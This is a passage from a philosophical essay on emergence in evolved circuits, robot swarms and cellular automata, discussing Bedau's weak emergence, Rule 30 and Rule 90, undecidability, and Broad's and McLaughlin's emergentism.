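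He also loaded the same 1,800 bits into a different part of the same chip. The circuit performed worse there, and needed about a hundred more generations to recover. It also worked reliably only within the temperature range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved. These tests resemble the comparison between wet and dry days in the warehouse. The bits stayed the same but the behaviour changed, so no model based only on the bits could have predicted it. An adequate model also needs the temperature and the physical properties of the particular cells.

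Paul Layzell's evolved radio, which Bird and colleagues describe, departed even further from what its designer intended. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a chosen frequency. Conventional oscillators get their timing from a capacitor discharging through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without them. He built a board with about 1,500 electronic switches, plugged transistors into it, and let a genetic algorithm decide which switches were on.

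A network of transistors oscillates only under precise conditions, which random circuits almost never meet. Preliminary experiments that rewarded only frequency and amplitude confirmed this. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise, to get evolution started. Ten of twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts.

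Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. On an oscilloscope, their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and colleagues concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the same laboratory. Each measurement lasted two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

A radio receiver needs an antenna and a very high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the faint signal. Here the copper tracks printed on the board acted as the antenna, and they led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The researchers confirmed the high impedance by observing that, in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby and fell when that person was grounded.

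It was foreseeable that a circuit could do well without oscillating, since the score rewarded noise. But Layzell's working model left out where the noise might come from. In that model, the tracks were wires, an open switch was a missing connection, and the computers across the room had nothing to do with the circuit. To predict the output, he had to add the radio waves in the laboratory as a new observable.

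Bird and colleagues regard the radio as a sensor that nobody designed. They know of only one earlier device that built its own sensors, an electrochemical "ear" that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Circuits evolved without constraints depend on particular components and surroundings, and may fail when these change. Constraining evolution makes circuits more robust but also rules out the unusual designs that unconstrained evolution can produce.

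Neither Thompson's circuit nor Layzell's controlled a robot. Most robot controllers evolve in simulation, where they cannot exploit effects that nobody programmed into the simulator. But the programmed effects may still allow behaviour that the programmer did not intend.

### Loopholes in simulators

The designers' model includes both their simulator and their expectations about what the simulator allows, and these can conflict. The 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues contains many examples, including these three:

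- **Landing aircraft.** One researcher evolved programs to control a system that brakes aircraft as they land, and gave better scores for gentler forces. Some programs scored perfectly by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. A real aircraft would have broken apart.
- **Five in a row.** Students wrote or evolved programs to play a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program won by playing extremely distant moves. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the new move, ran out of memory and crashed.
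- **The disabled gripper.** Researchers evolved movements for a simulated robot arm that had to move a box. They then disabled the gripper, so that the arm could no longer open it. Some of the evolved movements struck the box in such a way that the impact forced the gripper open and it closed on the box.

Each case needs a different correction to the model. The researcher's model already included the braking force, and only the relation between the force applied and the force recorded was wrong. With the gripper, the researchers had treated a quantity as constant when it could vary. A model of the board game that includes only marks on a grid needs a new observable, the opponent's memory.

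Cariani (2009), in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines*, argues that pure computation can recombine symbols but cannot create new kinds of element by itself, unless some of its states or processes are hidden from the observer. In the board game, the opponent's memory was hidden from someone who knew only the rules, but not from someone who had read the opponent's code. The winning move is therefore creative relative to the first person's model and combinatoric relative to the second's. Cariani accepts this, since he holds that novelty is always relative to an observer's model.

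A complete description of a simulator leaves little room for creative emergence inside it. The full program for hide-and-seek, for example, contained every variable needed to describe box surfing. For the same reason, a loophole such as the overflowing force exists only in the simulator, and it contributes to the reality gap when engineers move a controller to real hardware.

### Surprise as a test

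Designers seldom write their model down, so it is often unclear what a behaviour has departed from. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test that relies on the observer's reaction instead. They worried that researchers used the word "emergent" to avoid explaining their results. They point out that a programmer starts debugging when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, whereas researchers may simply record the unexpected behaviour of a group of artificial agents as emergent.

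Their test has three conditions:

1. *Design.* A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
2. *Observation.* An observer who knows the design completely describes the running system's overall behaviour in another language, L2.
3. *Surprise.* The causal link between the interactions in L1 and the behaviour in L2 is "non-obvious" to this observer, who is therefore surprised.

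People are easily surprised, as Ronald and colleagues note, so the surprise counts only if the observer still finds it hard to connect the two descriptions after some thought.

Ronald and colleagues applied the test to simulated birds that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds introduced in 1987. Each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their average heading, and move towards their average position. The L2 description is of a flock that parts smoothly around an obstacle and rejoins. They thought this had been a clear case of emergence in 1987. By the time they wrote, however, computer animators used the method so widely that observers had become used to it, and Ronald and colleagues thought the same program could be said to fail the test.

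A wall-following robot had two behaviours, one that steered it towards walls and one that steered it away from obstacles. Together they kept it travelling alongside a wall. The roboticist Luc Steels had called this emergent because the robot neither sensed nor used the category "equal distance from the wall", which an observer needs to describe what it does. Ronald and colleagues agreed that the designer and the observer used different languages, but the robot clearly failed their test for emergence because the result was not surprising, since anyone who knows the two behaviours can easily work it out.

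Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, later applied the test to robots with evolved controllers and concluded that these robots do show emergent behaviour, including wall following. Two robots can therefore follow a wall in the same way, but one can fail the test because an engineer combined two simple behaviours to produce the wall following, while the other passes because its controller evolved.

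Only some of the behaviour that robots evolve falls outside their designers' model, so it makes more sense to judge each behaviour separately than to make one judgement about all evolved robots. Floreano and Keller's robots, for example, evolved to drive with their six-sensor side in front, which does not fall outside the model because the reason is obvious to anyone who knows where the sensors are.

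The surprise test also differs from Cariani's definition, as Ronald and Sipper's imaginary example shows. An engineer evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors, and tests show that it collects 72% of the items it finds. The engineer can rely on that figure but still cannot explain how the sensors, motors and control program produce it. The robot therefore passes the surprise test every time the engineer thinks about it. But if it keeps collecting 72%, it has not departed from a model that predicts this percentage, as Cariani's definition requires.

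Behaviour can also be unexpected but easy to explain. The designers of hide-and-seek did not expect box surfing, but the surprise soon fades once somebody has read the simulator's movement rule. Cariani's definition concerns failures of prediction, while the surprise test concerns failures of explanation. A team that wants to know whether its robots will keep to their aisles needs accurate predictions. A team that has to adapt the robots to a new building also needs to know how they work, because a success rate measured in one building may not hold in another.

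### Six agents on a circle

The two wall-following robots raise the question of whether anyone can tell from a system's movements alone that its behaviour is emergent. Vega and Nowzari (2025) argue in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that nobody can, and give an example in which four different mechanisms produce identical movements.

They define an *information marker* as a measurable summary of the whole system that an observer can record, such as its average speed or centre of mass. A *group behaviour* is a label for a specified range of marker values. A system shows behaviour B when its marker M lies in a set η. The set must be restrictive enough that a system showing the behaviour can occupy only a limited part of its possible states.

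In the example, six agents travel anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1, at speed 1. They are evenly spaced and complete a turn every 2π seconds. The position of agent i at time t is

p(t) = (cos(iπ/3 + t), sin(iπ/3 + t)), with i = 1, …, 6.

(Vega and Nowzari print π/6 in place of π/3, but this would put all six agents on one half of the circle, and they describe them as evenly spaced.)

They call this behaviour *milling*, and define it with two markers. The average speed must be above zero, and the "circliness" must be exactly zero. Circliness compares the agents' distances from their centre of mass:

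circliness = (largest distance − smallest distance) / smallest distance

Here every distance is 1, so circliness is (1 − 1)/1 = 0 and the agents are milling. If one agent drifted out so that the largest distance became 1.2 and the smallest stayed at 1, circliness would be 0.2 and the agents would no longer be milling.

The same agents also show *diffusion*, which requires even spacing, but not *aggregation*, which requires the agents to be packed together. The marker for aggregation is compactness, which is 1 minus the share of the group's area that the agents' bodies cover, and it must be zero. The six agents form a hexagon with an area of about 2.6. If each had a body of radius 0.1, their bodies would cover about 7% of that area, and compactness would be 0.93.

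All these results follow from the agents' positions, so observers with the same records and definitions will agree on them. They disagree about whether the milling is emergent. The table gives Vega and Nowzari's four mechanisms and the class they assign to each. The last column adds the expected result of holding one agent still.

| What produces the circle | Vega and Nowzari's class | If somebody holds one agent still |
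|---|---|---|
| The six agents are parts of one rigid object, like ducks on a merry-go-round | No emergence | The others stop too |
| Separate objects drift in the same current | Nominal emergence | The others carry on until they reach it |
| Each agent turns one way when it sees another agent ahead, and the other way when it does not | Weak emergence | Agents that see it change course |
| Each agent uses a controller designed to circle a target and keep its distance from its neighbours | Weak emergence | Its neighbours adjust their spacing |

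Vega and Nowzari call emergence "weak" when each agent's movement depends on the others, so that there is feedback between them. Bedau uses the word for behaviour that can be derived only by simulation. The controller in the last row does not fit Bedau's definition, because an engineer could design it using mathematics that shows, without simulation, that it will produce a circle.

Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence is "ultimately subjective" and depends on what the observer perceives and already knows. They go further than Ryan, whose *Emergence is coupled to scope not level* (2007) ties emergence to how much of a system an observer includes and how finely the observer can see it. In Vega and Nowzari's example, two people watch the same six agents at the same scale but classify them differently because only one knows how the agents work.

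The example shows only that an observer's verdict depends on what the observer knows or guesses. Vega and Nowzari define their classes by the equations that govern the agents, so the correct class does not depend on anyone's beliefs. If the agents are parts of one rigid object, an observer who thinks they are reacting to one another is mistaken, and the class is still "no emergence". The recorded movements are not enough to identify the mechanism, so the observer has to rely on other knowledge or guesswork.

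An experiment can often show which explanation is correct. Holding one agent still would distinguish the rigid object from the current, and both from agents that react. Quinn and colleagues did much the same when they removed or turned one of their three robots to see how the others responded. Distinguishing the last two mechanisms in the table would take another test, such as moving the target that the agents in the last row are supposed to circle.

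### Whether this is only ignorance

If emergence is a departure from somebody's model, it can seem to be another name for ignorance. The worse a team's model of its system, the more emergence it will see, and a team that knew everything about its system would see none. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, treat this as a difficulty for any definition of emergence, because prior knowledge can make the same phenomenon look emergent to one observer and reducible to another.

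Bonabeau and Dessalles accept much of the objection. They conclude that emergence takes place entirely on the observer's side and that nothing would emerge without observers and their concepts. But they add that the "observer" can also be a scientific model or a computing device, with a definite set of observables and rules.

If a model states what it predicts, anyone can check whether a behaviour departs from it. In the same way, somebody has to set the weight limit for a lorry, but once it is written down, anyone with a weighbridge can check whether the lorry is overloaded. Layzell's target was a frequency within 1% of a given value and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. The unsteady circuits produced 10 to 50 millivolts, and anyone with an oscilloscope would have obtained the same result, whether or not it surprised them.

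Ronald and colleagues quote Cariani's definition of emergence as a physical system's deviation "from an observer's model of it". They say that researchers who adopt this definition should document their expectations before the experiment. The first step of Ronald and colleagues' test would then include those expectations as well as the design.

Markers like Vega and Nowzari's are convenient for writing such a forecast about groups of robots. A team whose robots start from random positions might predict that circliness will fall below 0.1 within 100 seconds in at least 18 of 20 runs. The threshold is above zero because real robots will never reach a circliness of exactly zero. If only 11 runs succeed, the forecast has missed by seven runs. The team can then check whether its existing observables explain the nine unsuccessful runs or whether it has to measure something new.

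Few designers of evolved robots have done this. Mitri and colleagues came close, and they could explain the error in their forecast with quantities they were already measuring, so the departure from their forecast was combinatoric in Cariani's terms.

Behaviour that departs from the designers' model shows only that this particular model was inadequate, and how much that matters depends on how good the model was. If a team tests its robots one at a time and is then surprised by a traffic jam, it has mainly learned that it should have tested them together. If the robots depart from the predictions of a detailed simulator that was right about a hundred earlier runs, that is much stronger evidence of something the designers had not understood.

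Behaviour that departs from the designers' model may or may not be ontologically emergent. Once Layzell knew about the radio waves, ordinary electronics explained why his circuits produced an output. Broad's archangel would have included the computers and the copper tracks in its calculations from the start. Thompson's circuit was harder to explain because he had not identified how the unconnected cells affected the rest. This is not evidence of a new law of nature, since both channels he proposed belong to known physics.

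A repaired model has to predict something besides the behaviour that prompted the repair, because designers can fit almost any set of past runs by adding enough variables. If radio waves explain the output of Layzell's unsteady circuits, then switching off the nearby computers or putting the board inside a metal box should reduce that output. If the output stayed the same, the explanation would be wrong, however well it fitted the original measurements.

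## Behaviour that can be found only by running the system

The hide-and-seek researchers had the full program of their simulator but had to run it for hundreds of millions of episodes to find out what the agents would learn. A team can have a model that is correct in every detail and still not know what follows from it until a computer has worked through the steps. Bedau's definition of weak emergence covers such cases.

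### What "only by simulation" rules out

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system S made of parts. A rule D, the "microdynamic", determines each part's next state from the present states of the parts, usually those nearby. A macrostate P is a property of the whole that consists entirely of the states of its parts, such as the number of robots in an aisle. P is weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation".

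The external conditions are whatever the rule does not supply. In a closed, deterministic system, they are only the starting state. If things enter from outside or chance plays a part, they also include every arrival and every chance event. To simulate the system, one applies D to the starting state, then to each result in turn, checking at each step whether P holds.

Bedau contrasts this with a "short-cut" derivation, such as a formula that gives the value of a property arbitrarily far into the future. If a shortcut exists, P is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found it. Even an ideal calculator would have to simulate a weakly emergent system, though it would do so faster than people can. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes weak emergence more than a matter of what people can know.

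Bedau's main example comes from the Game of Life. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. The R pentomino is a starting pattern of five live cells that grows irregularly and throws off gliders. Some patterns keep adding live cells for ever, and nobody knows a simple way to tell whether the R pentomino does without running it. When it is run, it settles down after 1,103 steps.

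Bedau therefore classes the pattern's limited growth as weakly emergent, but admits he knows of no proof that simulation is the only way to derive it. The evidence is that people have studied the game closely and found no other way. Similar claims about robots usually have less support, because few people have looked for a shortcut.

As Bedau accepts, weakly emergent behaviour can still be predicted by running the simulation before the event. Montes-Gonzalez's computer ran its simulated robots 120 times faster than real ones could move. At that speed, an accurate simulator can forecast behaviour well before the real robots produce it.

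### A rule with a shortcut

Rule 90 is a cellular automaton that works on a single row of cells. A cell is live in the next row if exactly one of its two neighbours is live in the present one. From a single live cell, with 1 for live and 0 for dead, the first five rows are:

```
row 0          1
row 1        1 0 1
row 2      1 0 0 0 1
row 3    1 0 1 0 1 0 1
row 4  1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

These rows are Pascal's triangle with each number reduced to whether it is odd or even. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd, which is Rule 90. Row t of the triangle consists of the binomial coefficients C(t, k) = t! / (k!(t − k)!), for k from 0 to t. Row 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, where only the end numbers are odd, so only the two end cells are live. Some of the zeros between them are in places that the pattern can never reach in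 that row.

The same thing happens whenever t is a power of two. The coefficients in row t are those of (1 + x)^t. Squaring 1 + x gives 1 + 2x + x², which becomes 1 + x² when the term with the even coefficient is dropped. Squaring ten times in this way gives 1 + x^1024. Row 1,024 therefore has two live cells, each 1,024 places from the starting cell, although the row before it has 1,024 live cells.

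Any other row t has 2^m live cells, where m is the number of 1s in t written in binary. For example, 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, which has six 1s, so row 1,000 has 64 live cells.

The shortcut also works for other starting rows. A cell in row 1,024 is live when, in the starting row, exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and 1,024 places to its right was live. If the starting row is random, the later rows look random too, but this formula still predicts them. A pattern's appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a shortcut. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) uses Rule 90 to illustrate the class of rules that produce random patterns. Stephen Wolfram, who devised the classification, held that nobody can predict what rules in that class will produce without running them.

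### Comparing the cost of two methods

Darley (1994), in *Emergent Phenomena and Complexity*, defines emergent systems as those for which simulation is the optimal means of prediction. Behaviour is therefore emergent when the best possible prediction by other means takes at least as many steps as simulation. To reach row 1,024 of Rule 90 by simulation, a computer has to update about a million cells. The formula needs only the eleven binary digits of 1,024, so row 1,024 is not emergent.

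In 2008, the philosopher Paul Hovda proposed treating emergence as a matter of degree, measured by the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact. Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, describe this measure as the length of a formal derivation from the initial conditions.

A glider in the Game of Life shows why degrees are useful. After four steps of simulation, the glider has regained its shape one cell further along a diagonal. If nothing gets in its way, it will repeat this for ever, so after a million steps it will have moved 250,000 cells. This derivation needs only four steps of simulation, while the R pentomino needs 1,103. Hovda's measure puts the two facts far apart on one scale, whereas a yes-or-no definition has to class the glider's behaviour as either emergent or not.

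### What mathematicians know about Rule 30

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated than Rule 90. If a cell or its right neighbour is live, the cell's next state is the opposite of its left neighbour's current state. Otherwise, it is the same as the left neighbour's current state. When the system starts from one live cell, that cell's states over time begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continue with no obvious pattern.

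Wolfram (2019) wrote in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that he had wondered about this column for more than 35 years, and he offered prizes for answers to three questions about it. The questions, as listed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, are whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether live and dead cells are equally common in it on average, and whether computing its nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n.

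In September 2026 the first question was still open. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) cites a proof by Erica Jen that if the starting row has a finite number of live cells, at most one column can eventually become periodic. Jen's proof doesn't settle whether the centre column could be that one. The paper itself shows that the centre column produced by such a row can't stay the same colour throughout unless the row is empty.

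*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some possible shortcuts. One kind of shortcut would be a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, that reads the binary digits of n and outputs the nth cell. It would need only about twenty steps for the millionth cell. The first 131,072 cells of the column are irregular enough that any such machine reading the last digit first must have at least 8,191 states. A larger machine or a different kind of shortcut might still exist.

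*Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if the starting row is random, every centre cell is live with probability one half. The proof does not apply to a single starting cell, which always produces the same sequence.

Other parts of the same pattern do have a shortcut. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* describes a regular sequence along the right-hand edge. Starting from row 0, the block of live cells at the end of each row has length 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6 and so on. Every even-numbered row ends in a single live cell with a dead one beside it, so row 1,000,000 must too. It therefore makes little sense to call Rule 30 as a whole weakly emergent, since the right-hand edge is not, although the centre column may be.

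A proof that computing the nth cell requires at least n steps would answer Wolfram's third question positively, but it would not show that simulation is the fastest method. The obvious simulation updates a number of cells proportional to n², because the pattern gets wider as it gets longer. The proof would not rule out a method that takes about n steps, which for the millionth cell would be roughly a million times faster than simulating.

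### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting its outcome takes as many steps as the process itself. He also conjectures that irreducible processes are everywhere, because almost any process that is not obviously simple can carry out every possible computation. Thorén and Gerlee call this conjecture "intriguing and very bold". Rule 90 is a reason not to read it too broadly, since its rows neither settle down nor repeat, yet a formula gives them.

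Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram neither explains exactly what "as many steps" means nor proves the claim, and examines several ways to make it precise. One is to compare how quickly the number of steps grows. Suppose a bacterium divides in two every generation and none die. Counting one new bacterium at a time takes 1,023 additions to reach generation ten. Doubling the total in each generation takes ten steps, and repeated squaring takes four multiplications. On this reading, a process is irreducible if there is no other method whose number of steps grows more slowly as the process runs for longer.

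This reading allows some methods to be faster than the robots. A simulator that always runs 120 times faster than the robots does not count as a reduction, because its running time grows at the same rate as theirs, but it still gives the answer in advance. A method whose running time grows more quickly can also finish first in a short run, and many robot trials last only a minute or so.

On another reading, a process is irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody has a method whose running time stays manageable in the worst case as the problem grows. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a computer made from all the atoms in the universe would need 10^62 centuries to do this for 100 towns, but the estimate applies only to a search through every possible route. Better algorithms regularly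 find the shortest route through 100 towns and prove that it is the shortest. When an exact solution is out of reach, it is often still possible to find a good approximation.

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only if the prediction has to cover all cases, extend infinitely into the future or be perfectly precise. Some irreducible automata become predictable when their cells are grouped into larger blocks. Designers seldom need predictions that are so general, long-range or precise. A warehouse team, for example, wants to know whether a jam is likely this afternoon and can usually do without the exact position of every robot.

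### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Undecidability is a stronger obstacle, and mathematicians can prove it. Turing's argument starts by supposing that a program H can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Somebody could then write a program K that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H's answer is yes, K runs for ever, and if it is no, K stops. When K's input is its own text, H's answer is about K itself, and K does the opposite. H is therefore wrong whichever answer it gives, so no such program can exist.

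The result also applies to any system in which one can build a general-purpose computer. In the Game of Life, streams of gliders can serve as signals, and patterns that fire or destroy gliders can form logic gates. John Conway, who invented the game, proved that such gates are enough to build a universal computer, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another automaton on a single row, can also carry out every possible computation.

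For Rule 110, no single method can tell for every starting row whether the computation the row encodes will stop. The theorem still allows a shortcut for any particular row, and separate methods might cover large families of rows. It also applies only to questions with no time limit. Anyone can find out which cells will be live in row 1,000 by computing 1,000 rows.

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues extended undecidability to physics in *More Really is Different* (2008). They studied the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet. The lattice is a grid of "spins", each either 0 or 1, and its energy depends on how neighbouring spins are set. The ground state is the arrangement with the lowest energy.

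Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins that work like logic gates. When an external field fixes the spins on one side of a block, the lowest-energy arrangement of the remaining spins puts the result of a chosen calculation on the opposite side. They tiled an infinite lattice with these blocks so that each layer represents one time step of a cellular automaton. The field along the edge sets the automaton's starting row, and the lattice's ground state (its lowest-energy arrangement) contains the automaton's entire history. If the automaton is universal, the lattice can encode any computation.

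Gu and colleagues also needed the computation to affect something a physicist would measure, so they added "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all 0 or all 1 depending on the state of one cell of the automaton. When these blocks are large enough, they dominate the lattice's magnetisation, the proportion of its spins that are 1. The magnetisation could then be used to work out how common live cells are over the automaton's whole history, which is undecidable. So no algorithm can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice from the forces between its spins. They prove the same for several other standard quantities, including how strongly distant spins are correlated.

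The researchers take this as evidence that even with a complete theory of microscopic forces, some large-scale laws would still have to be found by experiment and intuition. The proof covers a family of infinite lattices designed for the purpose. The researchers point out that many periodic Ising lattices can be solved, and they raise the objection that real systems are finite.

### Why a finite group of robots is different

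That objection is decisive for most questions about robots. Floreano and colleagues ran ten robots in one-minute trials and scored them every twentieth of a second, which makes 1,200 steps per trial. Each controller had thirty connections, so if the controllers also update at that rate, all ten together need 360,000 multiplications per trial. A laptop can easily run this simulation, even with the physics added, and the result shows whether the robots found the food.

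The question is still decidable without a time limit. A deterministic simulation on a computer with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually return to one it has been in before. From then on it repeats itself and produces no new behaviour. However, 1,000 bits of memory allow about 10^301 states, so the first repeat may take too long for anyone to observe.

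Testing every case can therefore take too long. Suppose a team wants to know whether any starting arrangement of ten small, identical robots leads to a pile-up. If it divides a three-metre by three-metre arena into 900 squares and ignores which way the robots face, there are about 9 × 10^22 arrangements. At a million trials a second, testing them all would take nearly three billion years. The team can instead test 1,000 arrangements chosen at random. If none leads to a pile-up, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all arrangements do, but it can't be sure that none does.

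*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) uses the term "trivial resource barrier" for cases where a simulation is possible but would take too much computation, and focuses on deeper barriers. For a robotics team, though, the resource barrier is often the only one that matters. A faster computer or a better simulator lets the team answer more questions by simulation, but neither could make the halting problem decidable.

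Apart from the computation involved, physical robots are hard to predict because their external conditions include every patch of dust and every flicker in a sensor. Bedau notes that predicting an open system exactly requires knowing all such accidents in advance, which is possible only "in principle". For real robots, even a perfect simulator would therefore give only the chances of different outcomes.

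### Where simulation ends

Bedau's definition depends on a clear distinction between simulation and other kinds of derivation. The philosopher Alan Baker (not the Baker of the hide-and-seek experiments) argues that nobody has drawn one.

A simulation follows the parts of a system step by step, but the modeller chooses the parts and the steps. A typical robot simulator treats each robot as one or two solid bodies and moves them forward a fraction of a second at a time. This is a shortcut compared with a finer simulator that would follow every tooth of every gear. But if only a simulation that leaves nothing out counts, nobody can run one for a real system.

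Baker also questions Bedau's own example. Running the R pentomino for 1,103 steps shows what it looks like at that point, but not that it will never start growing again, because no simulation can run through every future step. Showing that requires reasoning that the motionless clusters will stay as they are, the oscillating ones will repeat, and the departing gliders will not hit anything. The derivation is therefore partly simulation and partly ordinary mathematics.

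Baker considers the reply that "derivable only by simulation" does not mean "derivable by simulation alone". The mathematics was of no use until the simulation had reached step 1,103, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would apply there. Another reply is to avoid sorting derivations into two kinds. Huneman's *Emergence Made Ontological?* (2008) defines emergence as the incompressibility of a simulation process, so the question becomes whether anything shorter would give the same result. Hovda's measure also works well for the R pentomino, whose limited growth takes 1,103 steps of simulation and a short argument to derive.

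None of these replies removes the modeller's choice, because the length of a derivation depends on what counts as one step. This matters little to a robotics team, which already has a simulator and can ask whether any other method would answer its question faster.

A separate objection is that the definition picks out the wrong systems. If the centre column of Rule 30 has no shortcut, it is a perfect case of weak emergence, although it looks like noise. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* revises Bedau's account so that randomness at the level of the whole no longer counts. Thorén and Gerlee point out that large-scale order, which makes a system interesting, also provides shortcuts. For example, anyone who recognises a glider can predict where it will be later without simulating every cell. They suggest that the regularities have to be found by simulation, but can then be used to make predictions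 without it.

### Running a controller and forecasting evolution

In Montes-Gonzalez's experiment, one simulated episode of a minute is enough to find out what a team of robots with a known controller will do from a given starting position. But finding out by simulation which controller evolution will produce takes all 43,200 episodes of a run.

An evolutionary run also depends on random numbers, which decide the first genomes, the pairings and the mutations. In Bedau's terms, these numbers belong to the external conditions. If the designers have recorded the number that started the random sequence, they can repeat the run and get the same controller, but this takes as much computation as the original run and reproduces a result they already know. Before a new run, they can at best know how often each outcome occurs, as with the 12 to 8 split between food and poison signals in Floreano and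 colleagues' experiment. Estimating these frequencies takes many complete runs, unless theory or early signs within a run can replace them.

Predicting what evolution will produce can be easier or harder than predicting what an evolved robot will do. An engineer could foresee which side of Floreano and Keller's round robots would evolve to face forwards, but might well need a simulation to find the exact path of one of these robots through a maze. By contrast, Quinn and colleagues could explain the controller that evolved for their three robots, but they had no way to know in advance that evolution would produce it.

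Bedau describes an evolving system that became partly predictable after people studied enough runs. In Norman Packard's model, simulated agents search a grid for resources, and their genes determine how they react to what they sense. Agents that find enough resources reproduce, and mutation changes their offspring's genes. In runs with fixed mutation rates, populations did best when the rate was just below a band from 0.001 to 0.01. Well below the band, the whole population tended to get stuck with one strategy, and well above it, strategies changed too fast for good ones to last.

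The researchers then gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. They expected evolution to bring the rates down to the band, and it did. In one run they scrambled all the genes for behaviour at step 333,333, so the population had to start learning again. The average mutation rate rose sharply and then fell back as the agents recovered.

Bedau calls this pattern weakly emergent, because nobody can derive it from the rules for individual agents except by simulation. But the researchers had learned enough from the earlier runs to forecast where the mutation rate would go in the new ones without knowing which strategies the agents would evolve.

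## Whether any robot behaviour is irreducible in principle

Anyone with enough computing time could derive the mutation rates of Packard's agents, and everything else that Bedau calls weakly emergent, from the rules of the model. A behaviour reaches the fourth grade of unpredictability, irreducibility, only if no amount of computing time would be enough to derive it, because the facts about the parts do not determine it.

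### What the strict claim requires

Broad presented his view as an alternative to what he called mechanism. In its purest form, mechanism holds that every particle obeys the same elementary law, however complicated the thing it belongs to, and that we can use a single law of composition to work out how any group behaves from its members and their arrangement. The rule for adding forces is the model for such a law. If two robots push a crate at right angles to each other with forces of 3 newtons and 4 newtons, their combined push is 5 newtons, which we can calculate without trying it.

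Suppose a whole consists of parts A, B and C in the arrangement R. Broad called a property of this whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with a different arrangement. He called the additional law that connects the parts to such a property "trans-ordinal". Ordinary, "intra-ordinal" laws link events on the same level.

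Robots rarely meet Broad's definition, because it also counts knowledge of how the parts behave in other wholes. A team that has tested its robots only one at a time cannot deduce how they will react to each other, but it may learn this by testing pairs. A traffic jam is emergent in Broad's sense only if someone who knew how the robots behave alone, in pairs and in every other arrangement still could not deduce what they do in the arrangement that jams.

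Brian McLaughlin restated the idea in 1997 using supervenience. In his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its earlier entry, a property P of a whole is emergent if and only if:

1. P supervenes on the properties that the parts have separately or in other combinations, and it does so by a law of nature but not by logical necessity; and
2. some of the principles that link the parts' properties to P are fundamental laws, which means that no other laws imply them, even together with the initial conditions.

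A jam fails the first condition. The position and speed of every robot in the aisle, together with the meaning of the word "jam", determine whether there is a jam, without any further law of nature. Most of what people call the behaviour of a robot group is like this. The single file formed by Quinn and colleagues' three robots consists of the robots' positions, and a food call consists of lights that are on in certain places.

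If a fundamental law operated at the level of the group, some robot would have to move or signal in a way that does not follow from the laws governing robots and their components. In a passage that Wilson quotes, McLaughlin attributed a claim of this kind to the British emergentists, who held that certain structures of particles have fundamental powers to influence motion. Such powers need not contradict Newton. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, F = ma does not specify where forces come from, so a force that appeared only in living bodies would be added to the others.

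Samuel Alexander, a contemporary of Broad, held a milder view. He accepted that a perfect calculator who knew only physics could predict where all matter would go, but not what new qualities, such as life and mind, would appear. On this view, a group of robots might acquire a new quality while every robot still moved as physics predicts, so the view doesn't support the claim that their behaviour is irreducible.

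Michael Silberstein and John McGeever distinguished the two kinds of emergence in much the same way in 1999. They called a property epistemologically emergent if the parts determine it but people find it very hard to derive, and ontologically emergent if the whole has causal capacities that do not reduce to those of the parts and their relations. They thought that many popular examples, including those from chaos theory, were only epistemologically emergent, and looked for ontological emergence in quantum mechanics.

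Their main example there is entanglement. Measurements on two entangled particles are correlated in ways that separate descriptions of the particles cannot explain. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this affects only the values of properties that single particles already have, such as spin, and does not introduce a new kind of power. There is also no known way for entanglement between robots to affect where they drive.

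### Kim's argument that emergent causes have nothing left to do

In 1999 Jaegwon Kim argued that even if a property were ontologically emergent, it could not cause anything. Suppose a colony of robots has an emergent property called alarm, which a second later causes another, called panic. Let P be the complete state of all the robots during the alarm, and P* their complete state during the panic.

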